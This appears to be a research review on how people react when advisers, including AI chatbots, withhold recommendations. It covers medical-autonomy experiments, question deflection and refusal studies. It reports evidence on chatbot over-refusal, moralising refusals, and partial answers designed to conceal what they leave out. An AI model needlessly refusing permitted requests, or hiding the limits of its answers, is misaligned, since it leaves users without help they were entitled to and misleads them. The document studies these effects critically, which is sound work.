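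Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more toward it, even though they thought its advice less correct. People can give distant advice less weight and still move further because of it, so this result is compatible with a second experiment by Yaniv, in which the better-informed half of 48 students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. The nearby advice was about 24 years from the first estimate on average and the distant advice about 94, so these weights imply moves of roughly 8 and 16 years.

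### Advice that admits doubt

An unsure model could give an uncertain answer instead of withholding one, but users might not want it. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) cites several studies in which people took an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the two are at best weakly related. These findings might suggest that any admission of doubt makes advice less welcome.

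In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons distinguished advisers' doubt about an event from their doubt about themselves. Participants received advice about an uncertain event before making their own forecast. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability, gave a range or called one outcome more likely than another. When participants had to choose between advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

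A chatbot that slightly favours the move could therefore say "I'd put it at 60 to 40 in favour of going" without losing much credibility. Uncertainty is a weak reason to withhold a recommendation altogether, at least when the chatbot has a usable estimate. For a personal decision, however, the probability must refer to a specific outcome, such as the user still being glad of the move in two years.

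### Facts, verdicts and help with deciding

Judge-advisor studies usually define advice as a recommendation or an estimate, which makes it hard to learn whether people would be content with anything else. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared four types of advice, together with social support. Applied to the job question, the five kinds of help might look like this:

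| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation for an option | "Take the job in the other city." |
| Recommendation against an option | "Don't stay in your present job." |
| Information about the options | "Rents there are a fifth higher, and the firm promotes most of its managers from within." |
| Help with the decision process | "Give each job points for pay, prospects and distance from family, then add them up." |
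| Social support | "That's a hard choice to have to make." |

According to Jarrett (2010), in *How to give advice*, Dalal and Bonaccio had hundreds of students read about decisions, such as which job to apply for, and rate how satisfied they would be if a friend had given them various combinations of five kinds of help. Each student rated many combinations, and the researchers used the ratings to work out how much each kind of help contributed, a method known as policy capturing. The students reacted positively to all five kinds but consistently preferred information about one or more of the options.

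In the second study, new participants imagined asking an expert for advice on where to put a new shop, how to lay off surplus staff or how to invest an inheritance. They again valued information most, but this time they also especially welcomed a recommendation for a particular option, most of all for the investment.

Dalal and Bonaccio considered both the wish to decide accurately and the wish to keep control of the decision. Information can serve both, since it may improve the choice without making it for anyone. The preference for information supports an AI that gives no verdict only if its response contains facts about the options, such as the actual rents. The partial answer about what people who move for work usually weigh contains no such facts. Like the question "Which would you regret more in five years?", it is closer to help with the decision process.

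The participants also rated hypothetical help, and some of the options could combine information with a recommendation. A preference for information therefore doesn't show that people would be happy to lose the recommendation. Dalal and Bonaccio themselves suggested that advisers provide information "along with their recommendations". Asking a chatbot is also more like the second study than the first, since the user has requested advice and may regard the system as an expert. In that situation, people valued both information and recommendations.

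A recent experiment with AI advisers also suggests that people care about more than which option an adviser recommends. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed each of them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite, for instance telling someone devoted to their family to take a promotion because the money would help them care for their children.

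When asked whom they would consult, participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases. They may have wanted a new perspective that still took their priorities seriously. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the "opposite" option all along. All three advisers also gave a verdict, so the experiment shows only that agreement with the verdict matters less than one might expect.

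### When the adviser trusts the user

A chatbot that says "You know your own life, so this is your decision" withholds a recommendation but may also convey trust. Haran and Weisel tested whether people follow advisers more after the adviser has shown trust in them. Each adviser had earlier received ten points and sent either one or all ten to the participant. The participant received triple the points sent and could later return any number of them, or none. Sending all ten meant trusting the participant to be fair.

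The participants then judged which of two colours filled more cells of a grid. They saw the grid for one second, while the adviser had seen it for eight. When they disagreed with the adviser, participants with a trusting adviser switched to the adviser's answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for those with a distrustful one.

Trust also made poor advice more persuasive. In another experiment, 404 people estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing ten of them, with advice from someone who had seen either five or twenty. Given how much each side knew, the best weight for accuracy was 0.31 for advice based on five numbers and 0.72 for advice based on twenty. Participants gave too much weight to trusting advisers who had seen five numbers and far too little to distrustful advisers who had seen twenty.

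In a third experiment, with 609 people, participants followed an adviser more after watching that adviser trust someone else. Trust shown by someone other than the adviser made no significant difference, which showed that the effect depended on the adviser's behaviour.

Haran and Weisel's last study tested a situation closer to handing back a decision. In it, 202 employed people read a story in which a senior colleague either let them lead an important presentation or gave it to someone else, and later advised them on another matter. They were more willing to follow his advice if he had trusted them with the presentation, partly because they thought him more competent and partly because they wanted to return the favour.

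Unlike Jonathan and the trusting players, a chatbot has nothing to lose when it hands back a decision, so users may see its trust as a stock phrase or a way to avoid blame. A refusal can also suggest distrust, for example if it implies that the user couldn't cope with a frank answer. Haran and Weisel compared trust only with distrust, not with a neutral adviser, so the difference may come as much from resentment as from goodwill. In every experiment, the adviser also went on to give advice, so handing back one decision might make a user more receptive to a later recommendation, but the findings don't apply if the chatbot never makes one.

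### What should happen when the recommendation disappears

None of these experiments removed the recommendation and then measured the final judgement, so the predictions here are inferences. In the earlier example, the user rates the case for the job at 40 out of 100 and would move to about 48 on hearing the chatbot's rating of 60.

If the chatbot withholds its rating but still gives information about the two jobs, the user's final judgement should depend on which job the facts favour. Balanced facts should leave the user near 40, perhaps with more confidence. Facts that mostly favour the move should raise the rating, possibly beyond 48. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, as Yaniv argues, good reasons could sway them more than an unexplained rating. Most users should be fairly satisfied, except when they wanted an expert to choose for them, as with the inheritance.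 An AI that stops giving verdicts would then have less influence only if it also took care over how it selected and framed the facts.

If the chatbot withholds both the recommendation and the information, the user's answer would probably stay close to 40, unless further thought changes it. People who know little about the subject would probably lose the most, so they have the best reason to ask elsewhere. In Yaniv's second experiment, advice reduced the errors of the less knowledgeable students by 27% and those of the others by 6%.

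How much weight users give the next source probably depends on what the first chatbot did. A user who had no opinion and was flatly refused an answer still has none, and will probably give the next answer considerable weight, as Yaniv's blindfolded participants did. A user who was asked "Which would you regret more?" and answered has begun to form a view, and will probably hold on to it more firmly. If so, a reflective question would partly protect the user from careless advice later, but would also make them slower to accept good advice.

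## Doctors who leave the choice to the patient, and people who answer a question with a question

When neither of two treatments is clearly better, many doctors in the United States explain the risks and benefits of both and leave the choice to the patient. They withhold a recommendation because it might push the patient into something they don't want. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,867 participants, on how people judge advisers who do this.

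In each experiment, an adviser described two options and said that neither was objectively better. The adviser then either told the person to follow their own preferences or recommended one, for example by saying "if I were you, I would choose Treatment A". Kassirer and colleagues call the first approach "autonomy" and the second "paternalism", though people were free to ignore the recommendation. A chatbot takes the first approach when it lists what people usually consider before a move and says that the choice is the user's. Everyone in these experiments received information about the options, which Dalal and Bonaccio's participants valued more than any other kind of help. Any difference in the ratings therefore comes from the recommendation.

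### What doctors expected patients to want

Before the experiments, Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians whether giving their opinion or withholding it would make a better impression on a patient who wanted to know what to do. The physicians were split, with 56% expecting patients to find them more competent if they withheld it and 49% expecting patients to find them more helpful. About half expected such patients to be more likely to return (52%) and to recommend them to others (48%).

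Financial advisers were much surer that clients want an opinion. In a small survey of 38 of them, 82% thought that giving one would make them seem more competent, 89% thought it would make them seem more helpful, and 97% thought it would make clients more likely to come back. Answers to further questions suggested that doctors were thinking more about lawsuits and interfering with patients' preferences than about how helpful they would seem. Some physicians interviewed for *The views of women and their physicians on decision-making* (2025), a study of treatment for stress urinary incontinence, felt uncomfortable recommending a treatment even when a patient asked them to. Developers who keep a chatbot from giving verdicts may have the same worries about liability and undue influence, and may be equally unsure how users will react.

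### How people rated the advisers

In the first experiment, 196 people recruited in Chicago parks imagined choosing between two medical procedures and asking a Dr Kinsel what to do. They rated the doctor from 1 to 7 on competence (for example, how confident and knowledgeable the doctor seemed) and on helpfulness (including how worthwhile the visit was). They also rated how likely they would be to return or recommend the practice.

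The doctor who made a recommendation scored higher on all three measures. The gap in helpfulness was about half a point, so if you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the recommendation group would have given the higher rating roughly 60% of the time. Participants did not judge the doctor who respected patients' autonomy to be more ethical, and rated the two doctors about the same (5.15 with a recommendation and 5.08 without).

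The second experiment, with 451 people, added a choice between two retirement plans and a decision about how to approach an important presentation at work. Later experiments varied whether the person had asked for a recommendation and how much other help the adviser gave. The table shows the average ratings, first without and then with a recommendation:

| Situation | Competence | Helpfulness | Would return or recommend |
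|---|---|---|---|
| Medical procedure, Chicago parks | 4.68, 5.08 | 4.04, 4.58 | 3.76, 4.33 |
| Medical procedure, online | 5.18, 5.52 | 4.36, 5.43 | 3.67, 5.03 |
| Retirement plan | 4.82, 5.38 | 3.87, 5.04 | 3.50, 4.57 |
| Presentation at work | 5.78, 5.76 | 4.54, 5.35 | 4.45, 5.18 |
| Patient asked what to do | 4.98, 5.44 | 4.07, 4.93 | 3.84, 4.74 |
| Patient did not ask | 5.25, 5.45 | 4.29, 4.90 | 4.15, 4.70 |
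| No extra guidance | 5.21, 5.44 | 4.31, 5.07 | 4.04, 4.75 |
| Extra guidance | 5.59, 5.72 | 5.25, 5.63 | 5.02, 5.43 |

Withholding a recommendation lowered helpfulness ratings more consistently than competence ratings. The senior colleague who gave no recommendation about the presentation seemed less helpful than the one who did, but just as competent. In the first two experiments, lower helpfulness explained more of people's reluctance to return than lower competence did. Participants in the second experiment felt less confident and comfortable making the decision without a recommendation.

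The fourth experiment tested whether participants were only annoyed that the doctor had ignored a direct question. It gave 807 people a medical scenario either with or without a sentence in which the patient asks what to do. In both versions, participants preferred the doctor who made a recommendation. Withholding a recommendation lowered the intention to return to or recommend the doctor by 0.90 points when the patient had asked and by 0.55 when the patient hadn't, but the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

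The imaginary patients welcomed advice they hadn't requested, although unrequested advice made students defiant in the granola-bar experiments. The patients were torn between two options and were already consulting a doctor, so many of them probably wanted a recommendation even when the story didn't have them ask for one.

In the fifth experiment, some of the 806 participants had an adviser who made more effort. This adviser went through similar cases, described what the people in them had chosen, and then helped the participant either reach their own decision or understand the recommendation. The extra guidance improved ratings of both kinds of adviser and halved the gap between their helpfulness ratings, from 0.76 points to 0.38.

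An adviser who gave extra guidance but no recommendation scored slightly higher for helpfulness (5.25) than one who gave a recommendation without the guidance (5.07). This suggests that developers who don't want a chatbot to give verdicts could make up for much of the lost helpfulness by having it describe what people in similar positions chose and why, instead of giving only the usual list of considerations.

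Participants in the fifth experiment also said which option they would choose, and about 92% of those who received a recommendation followed it. If the two options were otherwise equally attractive, half would have chosen the recommended one anyway, so the advice swayed about four in ten of them. An adviser who withholds a recommendation from someone this undecided gives up a lot of influence. But the participants had nothing at stake, so a real patient might follow a doctor less readily.

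### When another adviser is available

The third experiment comes closest to showing whether people would leave. Its 802 participants imagined facing a medical decision and read about a friend who had been through something similar. Some read about only one of the friend's doctors and said whether they would want that doctor during their own illness. Of those who read about the doctor who made a recommendation, 89.1% said yes, compared with 77.9% of those who read about the doctor who left the choice to the friend.

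Other participants read about both doctors and had to pick one, and 67.5% picked the doctor who gave a recommendation. Most people would therefore accept an adviser who withholds the answer when they know of no alternative, but about two thirds prefer one who gives it when they can compare the two, as most chatbot users can.

### A real decision about raffles

Kassirer and colleagues used real money in the last experiment. Each of 805 people chose between two raffles in which they could win a few dollars or a gift card, or lose 10 or 12 cents. Raffle A usually paid out the same day, while the largest prize in raffle B came two weeks later. Participants first rated how difficult they found the choice, then received advice from a fictitious expert who had supposedly watched earlier draws.

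The expert always said it was impossible to know which raffle was objectively better, and then either recommended one or told the participant to choose whichever felt more comfortable. Participants rated the expert and decided how much the expert should earn, from 0 to 10 cents.

On average, making a recommendation didn't reliably change the expert's ratings or pay, but it did help with participants who found the choice hard. The regression predicts that someone who rated the difficulty 7 out of 7 would pay an expert about 1 cent more for making a recommendation, whereas someone who rated it 1 would pay about 0.9 cents less. The harder participants found the choice, the lower they rated experts who made no recommendation, while ratings for experts who made one stayed about the same. The average difficulty was only 3.45, which may explain why this experiment didn't find the general preference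 for recommendations seen in the first five, which used deliberately agonising choices.

The evidence for this pattern is modest. If difficulty made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4% of the time for pay, 5% for willingness to use the expert again, and 10% for helpfulness. The pattern does fit the granola-bar results, in which students with a clear favourite also disliked being told what to choose. Applied to chatbots, it suggests that a user who has almost decided to take the job won't mind hearing "It's your choice", but one who has struggled with the decision for a week will. The user who is struggling is also more likely to have asked.

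Participants rated the expert again after learning what they had won or lost. The result did not affect their opinions of experts who had made a recommendation. In a press release from Chicago Booth, Levine said that doctors seem more worried than other experts about being blamed later. The raffle results suggest that this worry is exaggerated, but nobody could lose more than 12 cents, and a patient with a damaged nerve may be more likely to blame the doctor.

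The six experiments used choices with no right answer, so they show how withholding a recommendation affects the adviser's reputation, but not whether it leads people to make better or worse decisions. If 92% of people would follow a recommendation, a bad one could do a lot of harm. Kassirer and colleagues also suggest that regularly getting recommendations may weaken people's ability to decide for themselves, which would take a much longer study to detect.

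### Incompetence, unwillingness or reactance

Kassirer and colleagues think that people look for an explanation when an adviser makes no recommendation. People may suppose that the adviser lacks the knowledge or confidence to make one, or has an opinion but won't share it. Experts understand that some decisions have no right answer, but a patient may find this hard to accept and suspect that the doctor is hiding something.

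The ratings support this explanation only indirectly, because the main measures did not record why participants thought the adviser had held back. Lower competence ratings suggest that participants doubted the adviser's ability. Lower helpfulness ratings might mean that participants thought the adviser was unwilling to help, or only that they had received less help.

The results also weaken the case for handing back a decision as a sign of trust. In Haran and Weisel's story, a senior colleague gained goodwill by letting an employee lead a presentation, but that was an opportunity for the employee, while the decision was a burden for the patients.

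Reactance theory seems to predict that people prefer an adviser who leaves them free to choose, but only people who found the decision easy did. The theory can still explain the other results if participants felt entitled to a recommendation and resented losing it. But then the loss should have felt much worse to patients who had asked for one, and the fourth experiment found no reliable sign of this. The main ratings did not cover anger or a perceived threat to freedom, so they can't rule out reactance.

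Further experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. A doctor could say, "I have a firm view, but the hospital doesn't let me share it." Patients would have no reason to think the doctor incompetent, and they would blame the hospital for the silence. If ratings are low because the doctor seems incompetent and unwilling, they should recover. If reactance explains the low ratings, patients should stay annoyed or become more annoyed, because someone is now openly keeping the opinion from them.

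Researchers could also ask how much people want this doctor's opinion. Reactance should make them want it more, as it did with the censored speeches, whereas people who think the doctor incompetent should want it less and look for another doctor. In a third test, the doctor could give the recommendation ten minutes later. This should remove most of the reactance, but people who had come to doubt the doctor's ability would still give the advice little weight.

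The distinction matters for how a chatbot should explain why it isn't answering. "I don't know enough to say" may satisfy a user who feels entitled to an answer, but it confirms any suspicion that the chatbot is incompetent. "I could give you an opinion, but my developer doesn't allow it" protects the chatbot's reputation for competence but may well provoke reactance.

### Patients who really had to choose

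Interviews with patients suggest that people make both inferences in real situations as well as imagined ones. For *Cancer Patients' Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making* (2025), Huijgens, Hillen and colleagues interviewed 24 people in the Netherlands with early breast or prostate cancer. One complained that "you do withhold advice from the patient", which implies that the doctors had advice to give. Others wanted help with the decision but seemed to believe that their doctors couldn't give it.

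A third patient had sometimes been angry in the two weeks before deciding. The patient was angry about having too much freedom and thought the doctor should bear the responsibility, so this was not reactance. Researchers who measured only anger would mistake it for reactance unless they also asked what the person was angry about.

Patients coped with the choice by searching the internet and talking to family, friends, their general practitioner or other specialists. Some of this took the place of a recommendation from their doctor, but people with cancer do the same when their doctor has made a clear recommendation, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers also interviewed only patients who had felt burdened by the choice, and excluded another 13 who reported no burden on the screening questionnaire.

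Even in this group, most were later satisfied that they had been given a choice, and some thought the struggle had been necessary. Kassirer and colleagues collected their ratings within minutes, so they could not have detected such a change. A user who is irritated that a chatbot won't say whether to move might be glad of it months later.

Patients with a severe bowel disease had similarly mixed reactions in *Navigating Treatment Selection in Acute Severe Ulcerative Colitis* (2026). One was disconcerted when doctors laid out the options and asked which one the patient wanted, and objected, "I didn't go to med school!" Another felt most empowered when she had the final say, with support from her doctor and family.

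### Answering a question with a question

The doctors in these experiments openly left the decision to the patient. An adviser can also avoid answering by asking a question in return, which is harder to recognise as a refusal. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2020), in *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions*, compared this tactic with other responses in eight experiments. They use "deflection" only for this tactic.

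Their examples come mostly from negotiations. A job candidate who has no other offers and is asked "Do you have any other offers?" may lose money by saying no, and may lose the interviewer's trust by lying or refusing to answer. The candidate could instead ask, "Are you planning to make me an offer?"

Several of the experiments involved selling a painting. According to HKUST (2022), participants played the seller and knew they could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection. When they asked about this, the buyer, played by a research assistant, gave one of four scripted responses:

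| Buyer's response | Effect on the price | Effect on trust and liking |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | The buyer paid more | Sellers trusted and liked the buyer |
| Declined to say | The buyer paid less than an honest one | Trust and liking fell |
| Lied | The buyer did even better than by deflecting | Trust fell sharply once sellers learned of the lie |
| Asked "How much do you want for this piece?" | The buyer paid less than an honest one | Sellers trusted and liked the buyer more than one who declined |

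The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Respond to Questions in Negotiation* describes a version in which participants read a transcript. The seller asks whether the buyer has heard of the artist, Jim Brine. One buyer replies, "I'm not prepared to discuss my collection right now", and another asks, "Didn't he pass away recently?" Participants trusted and liked the second buyer more and were more interested in negotiating with that buyer again.

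At first, readers reacted even better to buyers who lied, said something true but misleading, or answered a different question than to buyers who deflected. Once readers learned that the buyer had hidden something, they reacted better to the deflection than to the other responses.

Bitterly and Schweitzer explain that deflection has an advantage because someone who declines to answer seems to be hiding information, while someone who asks a question seems to want information. Sellers responded well to apparent curiosity, and they liked follow-up questions better than unrelated ones. Declining can also give the answer away. In Wharton@Work's *Why You Need to Learn the Art of Deflection* (2020), Schweitzer points out that a candidate who won't discuss other offers probably has none. Similarly, a user whose chatbot declines to comment on the job may guess that it would have called the move a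 mistake.

Answering a question with a question also changes the subject. People are normally expected to answer questions. Someone who deflects with a question breaks this rule but also relies on it, because the other person feels obliged to reply. Bitterly and Schweitzer call this a paradox. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that most people in the experiments never returned to their original question after a deflection, even when they could earn money by doing so.

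### When people notice that an answer is missing

Politicians often avoid a question by answering a different one. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) call this a dodge and test how often listeners notice it. In the first of their four experiments, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version of the clip, but the moderator asked him about either health care or illegal drugs. Participants then tried to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four.

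Among participants with no special instructions, 88% remembered the question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. Guessing would produce 25%. Many wrongly recalled a question about health care, so his answer seems to have replaced the question in their memory. When the researchers told people in advance to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered the dodged question.

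The speaker was less successful at dodging when the question was about the War on Terror, which has little to do with health care. In this second experiment, 70% of listeners remembered the question, compared with 54% when it was about drugs. Their combined rating of him for trust, likability, honesty and competence was also lower, at 2.75 out of 6. He scored 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs and 3.46 when he answered the question, and the difference between those two scores could be due to chance.

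Fluency also affected the speaker's ratings. His rating fell to 2.78 when he answered the right question with pauses and "um"s, but was 3.24 when he fluently answered the question about drugs. A chatbot that talks smoothly about moving costs might likewise get better ratings than one that gives a real recommendation awkwardly. Developers who rely on satisfaction scores would then reward the less useful response.

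However, users should notice dodges more easily than these listeners did. In the fourth experiment, the question stayed on the screen during the answer, and 88% of viewers remembered it despite the dodge. A chat window also shows the question, at least until a long response pushes it out of view. Users also wrote the question themselves and want the answer, whereas Rogers and Norton's participants were only watching other people talk. The researchers thought people in a conversation might notice more dodges because they care about the answer, or fewer because talking takes up their attention.

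### Why a question may work less well for a chatbot

The sellers wanted private information that the buyers had good reason to protect. The sellers could set a price without it, and one who forgot to ask again lost some money and may not have realised it. The user who asks about the job wants help with a decision about their own life. If the chatbot asks which choice they would regret more, they can answer and enjoy the conversation, but they are unlikely to forget their original question because they still have to give the employer an answer by Friday.

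The user also has less reason to think the question comes from curiosity. A clarifying question has an obvious purpose, but "Which would you regret more?" might come from an adviser who wants to help the user think or from one who wants to avoid committing to an answer. After three such questions and no recommendation, avoidance is the more likely explanation, and the user is in the same position as the sellers who found out that the buyer had hidden something. The user may still trust the chatbot more than if it had lied, but that doesn't help someone who wants an answer.

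An adviser who responds with a question should at first get a better reaction than one who refuses to answer, because people feel obliged to answer questions and tend to assume there is a reason for them. Whether the advantage lasts probably depends on whether a recommendation follows. Bitterly and Schweitzer did not study people who needed advice, and the advisers in Kassirer and colleagues' experiments did not answer with questions. Researchers could fill this gap by giving people a difficult decision with real consequences, having an adviser either decline to answer or ask a question, and measuring trust both immediately and after the conversation ends without a recommendation.

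## Chatbot refusals: wording, reasons and frequency

A chatbot that refuses may say only "I can't answer that," whereas the doctors in Kassirer and colleagues' experiments explained both treatments before leaving the choice to the patient. Researchers have varied the wording, reasons and frequency of chatbot refusals, mostly to see how dissatisfied users become.

### Five responses compared

In 2024, Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared several styles of denial in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials without a justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues adapted three of those styles (direct refusal, refusal with reasons and redirection) for their refusal experiment, added a partial answer, and compared all four with a full answer.

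Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots and put two ready-made questions to each, so the researchers collected ratings of 3,840 responses. One question in each pair came with an innocent motive and the other with a harmful one. A participant who asked how to make fire without matches, for instance, was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence. For some participants the chatbots withheld answers only from the innocent requests, and for the rest only from the harmful ones. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and one of each other kind of response. The table shows the estimated average ratings from 1 to 7:

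| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while a partial answer lowered it by 1.41, or about 60% less. Partial answers also frustrated people less than direct refusals and left them more willing to use the chatbot again. Giving reasons for a direct refusal made it seem far more transparent but restored only about a fifth of the lost satisfaction.

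The user's motive explained none of the variation in satisfaction or frustration, and about 2% of the variation in how helpful people found the response. Whether the response matched participants' expectations explained far more. But someone who has just called a response satisfying is likely to say that it matched their expectations too, so the two ratings may reflect the same judgement.

In one exception to the finding about motives, people with a harmful motive were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal than people with an innocent motive, perhaps because they expected to be refused. The two groups were equally satisfied with partial answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals. However, they rely on individual regression coefficients that their design can't separate, because a refusal of an innocent request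 always counted as "misaligned" and a refusal of a harmful one never did. The 0.7-point difference comes from adding up all the coefficients that apply to each group.

### Did people notice that the partial answer was partial?

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers to keep users safe and content. This advice has a weakness, because their partial answers were meant to hide what was missing. They told GPT-4o to write responses that seemed cooperative but stayed vague, and not to mention any limits. Their example was a sentence about chemical processes whose outcomes depend on "numerous environmental factors".

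The transparency ratings suggest that many participants didn't realize the chatbot was holding something back when it gave a partial answer. They rated the partial answer about as transparent as the refusal with reasons (4.41 against 4.25), although only the refusal disclosed that information was being withheld. Participants did notice that the partial answer fulfilled less of the request than a full one, but they may have thought the chatbot was simply mediocre.

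Each exchange also ended after a single response. A real user who needed the detail would ask for it, get another vague paragraph, and probably start to suspect the chatbot was stalling. Readers of Bitterly and Schweitzer's negotiation transcripts likewise viewed evasive buyers less favourably once they learned the buyers had hidden something.

A more honest partial answer would give the general information and state what it leaves out, but nobody in the experiment saw one. The closest response was the redirection, which openly declined and then offered related information. It scored 1.33 points lower for satisfaction than the partial answer. Some of that difference is probably due to admitting the refusal, and the rest may come from the change of subject, so an honest partial answer on the original subject should score between the two.

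The choice of questions also favored the partial answer. Participants asked things like "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and general information can teach someone a good deal about how vaccines work. Someone deciding whether to move for a job would probably find a partial answer less satisfying than these participants did, because general information about moving for work doesn't tell them whether to take the job, but they would still prefer it to "I can't answer that."

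Users don't get many partial answers. When Zheng and colleagues put similar requests to nine language models, the models gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Developers train models partly with reward models, programs that score candidate responses. The reward models in the study often ranked the partial answer last, so training with them would steer a chatbot away from the refusal that users mind least.

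### Moral and technical reasons

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how people judged responses to their own requests rather than to imagined ones. The data come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see responses from two language models side by side, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch used 49,938 comparisons, each based on a single request.

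Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted the rest with an accuracy of about 88%. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or propriety. A technical refusal cites a lack of information or ability, as when a model has no access to today's gold price. Some responses contain a disclaimer, meaning that the model mentions such a concern but tries to answer anyway. The table shows how often each kind of response won the vote:

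| Response | Won, all comparisons | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | not applicable |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ethical refusals almost never won against an ordinary answer. They tied in 41% of all comparisons, probably often because the other model had also refused or had answered badly.

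Reactance theory would predict the difference between ethical and technical refusals, because a moral reason seems directed at the person who asked. But technical refusals were also compared with weaker answers. If one model admits that it can't look up the gold price and the other makes up a figure, a sensible voter may prefer the admission. Pasch's regressions adjust for which models were compared and how long their responses were, and still show a drop in the win rate of about 37 percentage points for ethical refusals and 21 for technical ones. They don't adjust for what people had asked, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to resentment.

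Voters were a little more forgiving when the refusal had an obvious justification. Pasch took the requests that had been refused on ethical grounds and ran them through a moderation tool, which flags content such as violence or illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. About 70% of the refused requests were unflagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A request for job advice is more like these than like a request for help with a crime, so users would have little patience with a moral reason for refusing it.

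Longer ethical refusals also did better. Refusals one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average is 8%. Refusals that stuck closely to the content of the request had a smaller advantage of 1.6 points. A long refusal may contain an explanation, an alternative or both, so the voters might have been rewarding help more than courtesy. Length made no reliable difference to the win rate of technical refusals, perhaps because "I don't have access to live prices" needs no elaboration.

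Answers with disclaimers lose far fewer votes than refusals do. An ordinary answer wins roughly a third of its contests with other ordinary answers, and an answer with a disclaimer still won about a quarter. "I can't know how much you would miss your family, but I'd take it" would count as an answer with a disclaimer. A developer who worries about overconfident advice could therefore have the chatbot state its reservations and still recommend something.

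These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred a refusal with reasons to one without, even though the reasons usually concerned possible harm. Both results could hold if people prefer a moral reason to no reason, but prefer a technical reason to a moral one. It may also matter whether the chatbot explains what could go wrong or condemns the request. To test these explanations, researchers would have to vary the reason while keeping the request and the competing answer the same, which neither study did.

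### How current models refuse

When recent models give a reason for refusing a harmful request, it is nearly always a moral one. Li and colleagues sent their 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the 77% of responses in which the model delivered nothing that the user had asked for:

| Reason for the refusal | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% |
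| No reason | 23% |
| The model's own rules forbid it | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

The models that mostly gave no reason were older ones. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92%. Li and colleagues distinguish moral reasons from appeals to the developer's rules because citing rules puts the blame on a third party, whereas citing ethics presents the judgement as the model's own and puts the blame on the request.

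Refusals have also become blunter. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0 and 4%. None of the 16 models softened a refusal by expressing doubt. But 39% of refusals supplied some useful alternative, and 55% offered to help with something else. Such content may have helped the longer refusals in Chatbot Arena.

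In Li and colleagues' study, refusals were much rarer for prompts that sought specialised advice (47%) than for those about violent crime (95%). Every prompt was harmful, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a chatbot would decline to advise on a job, and the study did not test how users react to refusals. A moral tone may do more damage in some conversations than in others, such as those about mental health, where a refusal can feel like a rejection.

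### Two refusals or four

People who use a chatbot every day may react differently to its fourth refusal than to its first. Nahar and colleagues tested this by dividing 599 participants into five groups and showing each person an AI's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions, such as "Can spicy food cause ulcers?" The AI answered every question in one group, refused two questions in two groups, and refused four in the other two. Half of its answers were true and half were false.

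Every refusal began with a statement that the AI could not answer. In one of the groups with two refusals and one of the groups with four, a reason followed, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers (about 3.8 out of 5), less satisfied with false ones (about 3.0) and least satisfied with refusals (between 1.2 and 1.9). They also rated false answers less accurate than true ones (about 3.1 against 3.9). Nahar and colleagues infer that people value a definite response even when they consider it less accurate, and that training a model on user ratings may teach it to guess.

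The inference holds only for answers that people doubt, because the experiment doesn't show that anyone would rather have an answer they had recognised as wrong. The false answer's accuracy rating of 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so a typical participant thought it might well be right. Someone unsure whether spicy food causes ulcers learns something from a plausible answer, or believes they have.

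Participants approved of refusals in principle but gave unexplained ones scores close to the minimum. At the end of the experiment, most agreed that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information (4.12 out of 5 on average), and many felt reassured when an AI admits its limits (3.72). A developer who surveyed users about their general attitudes would get much more favorable answers than one who asked them about a refusal they had just read.

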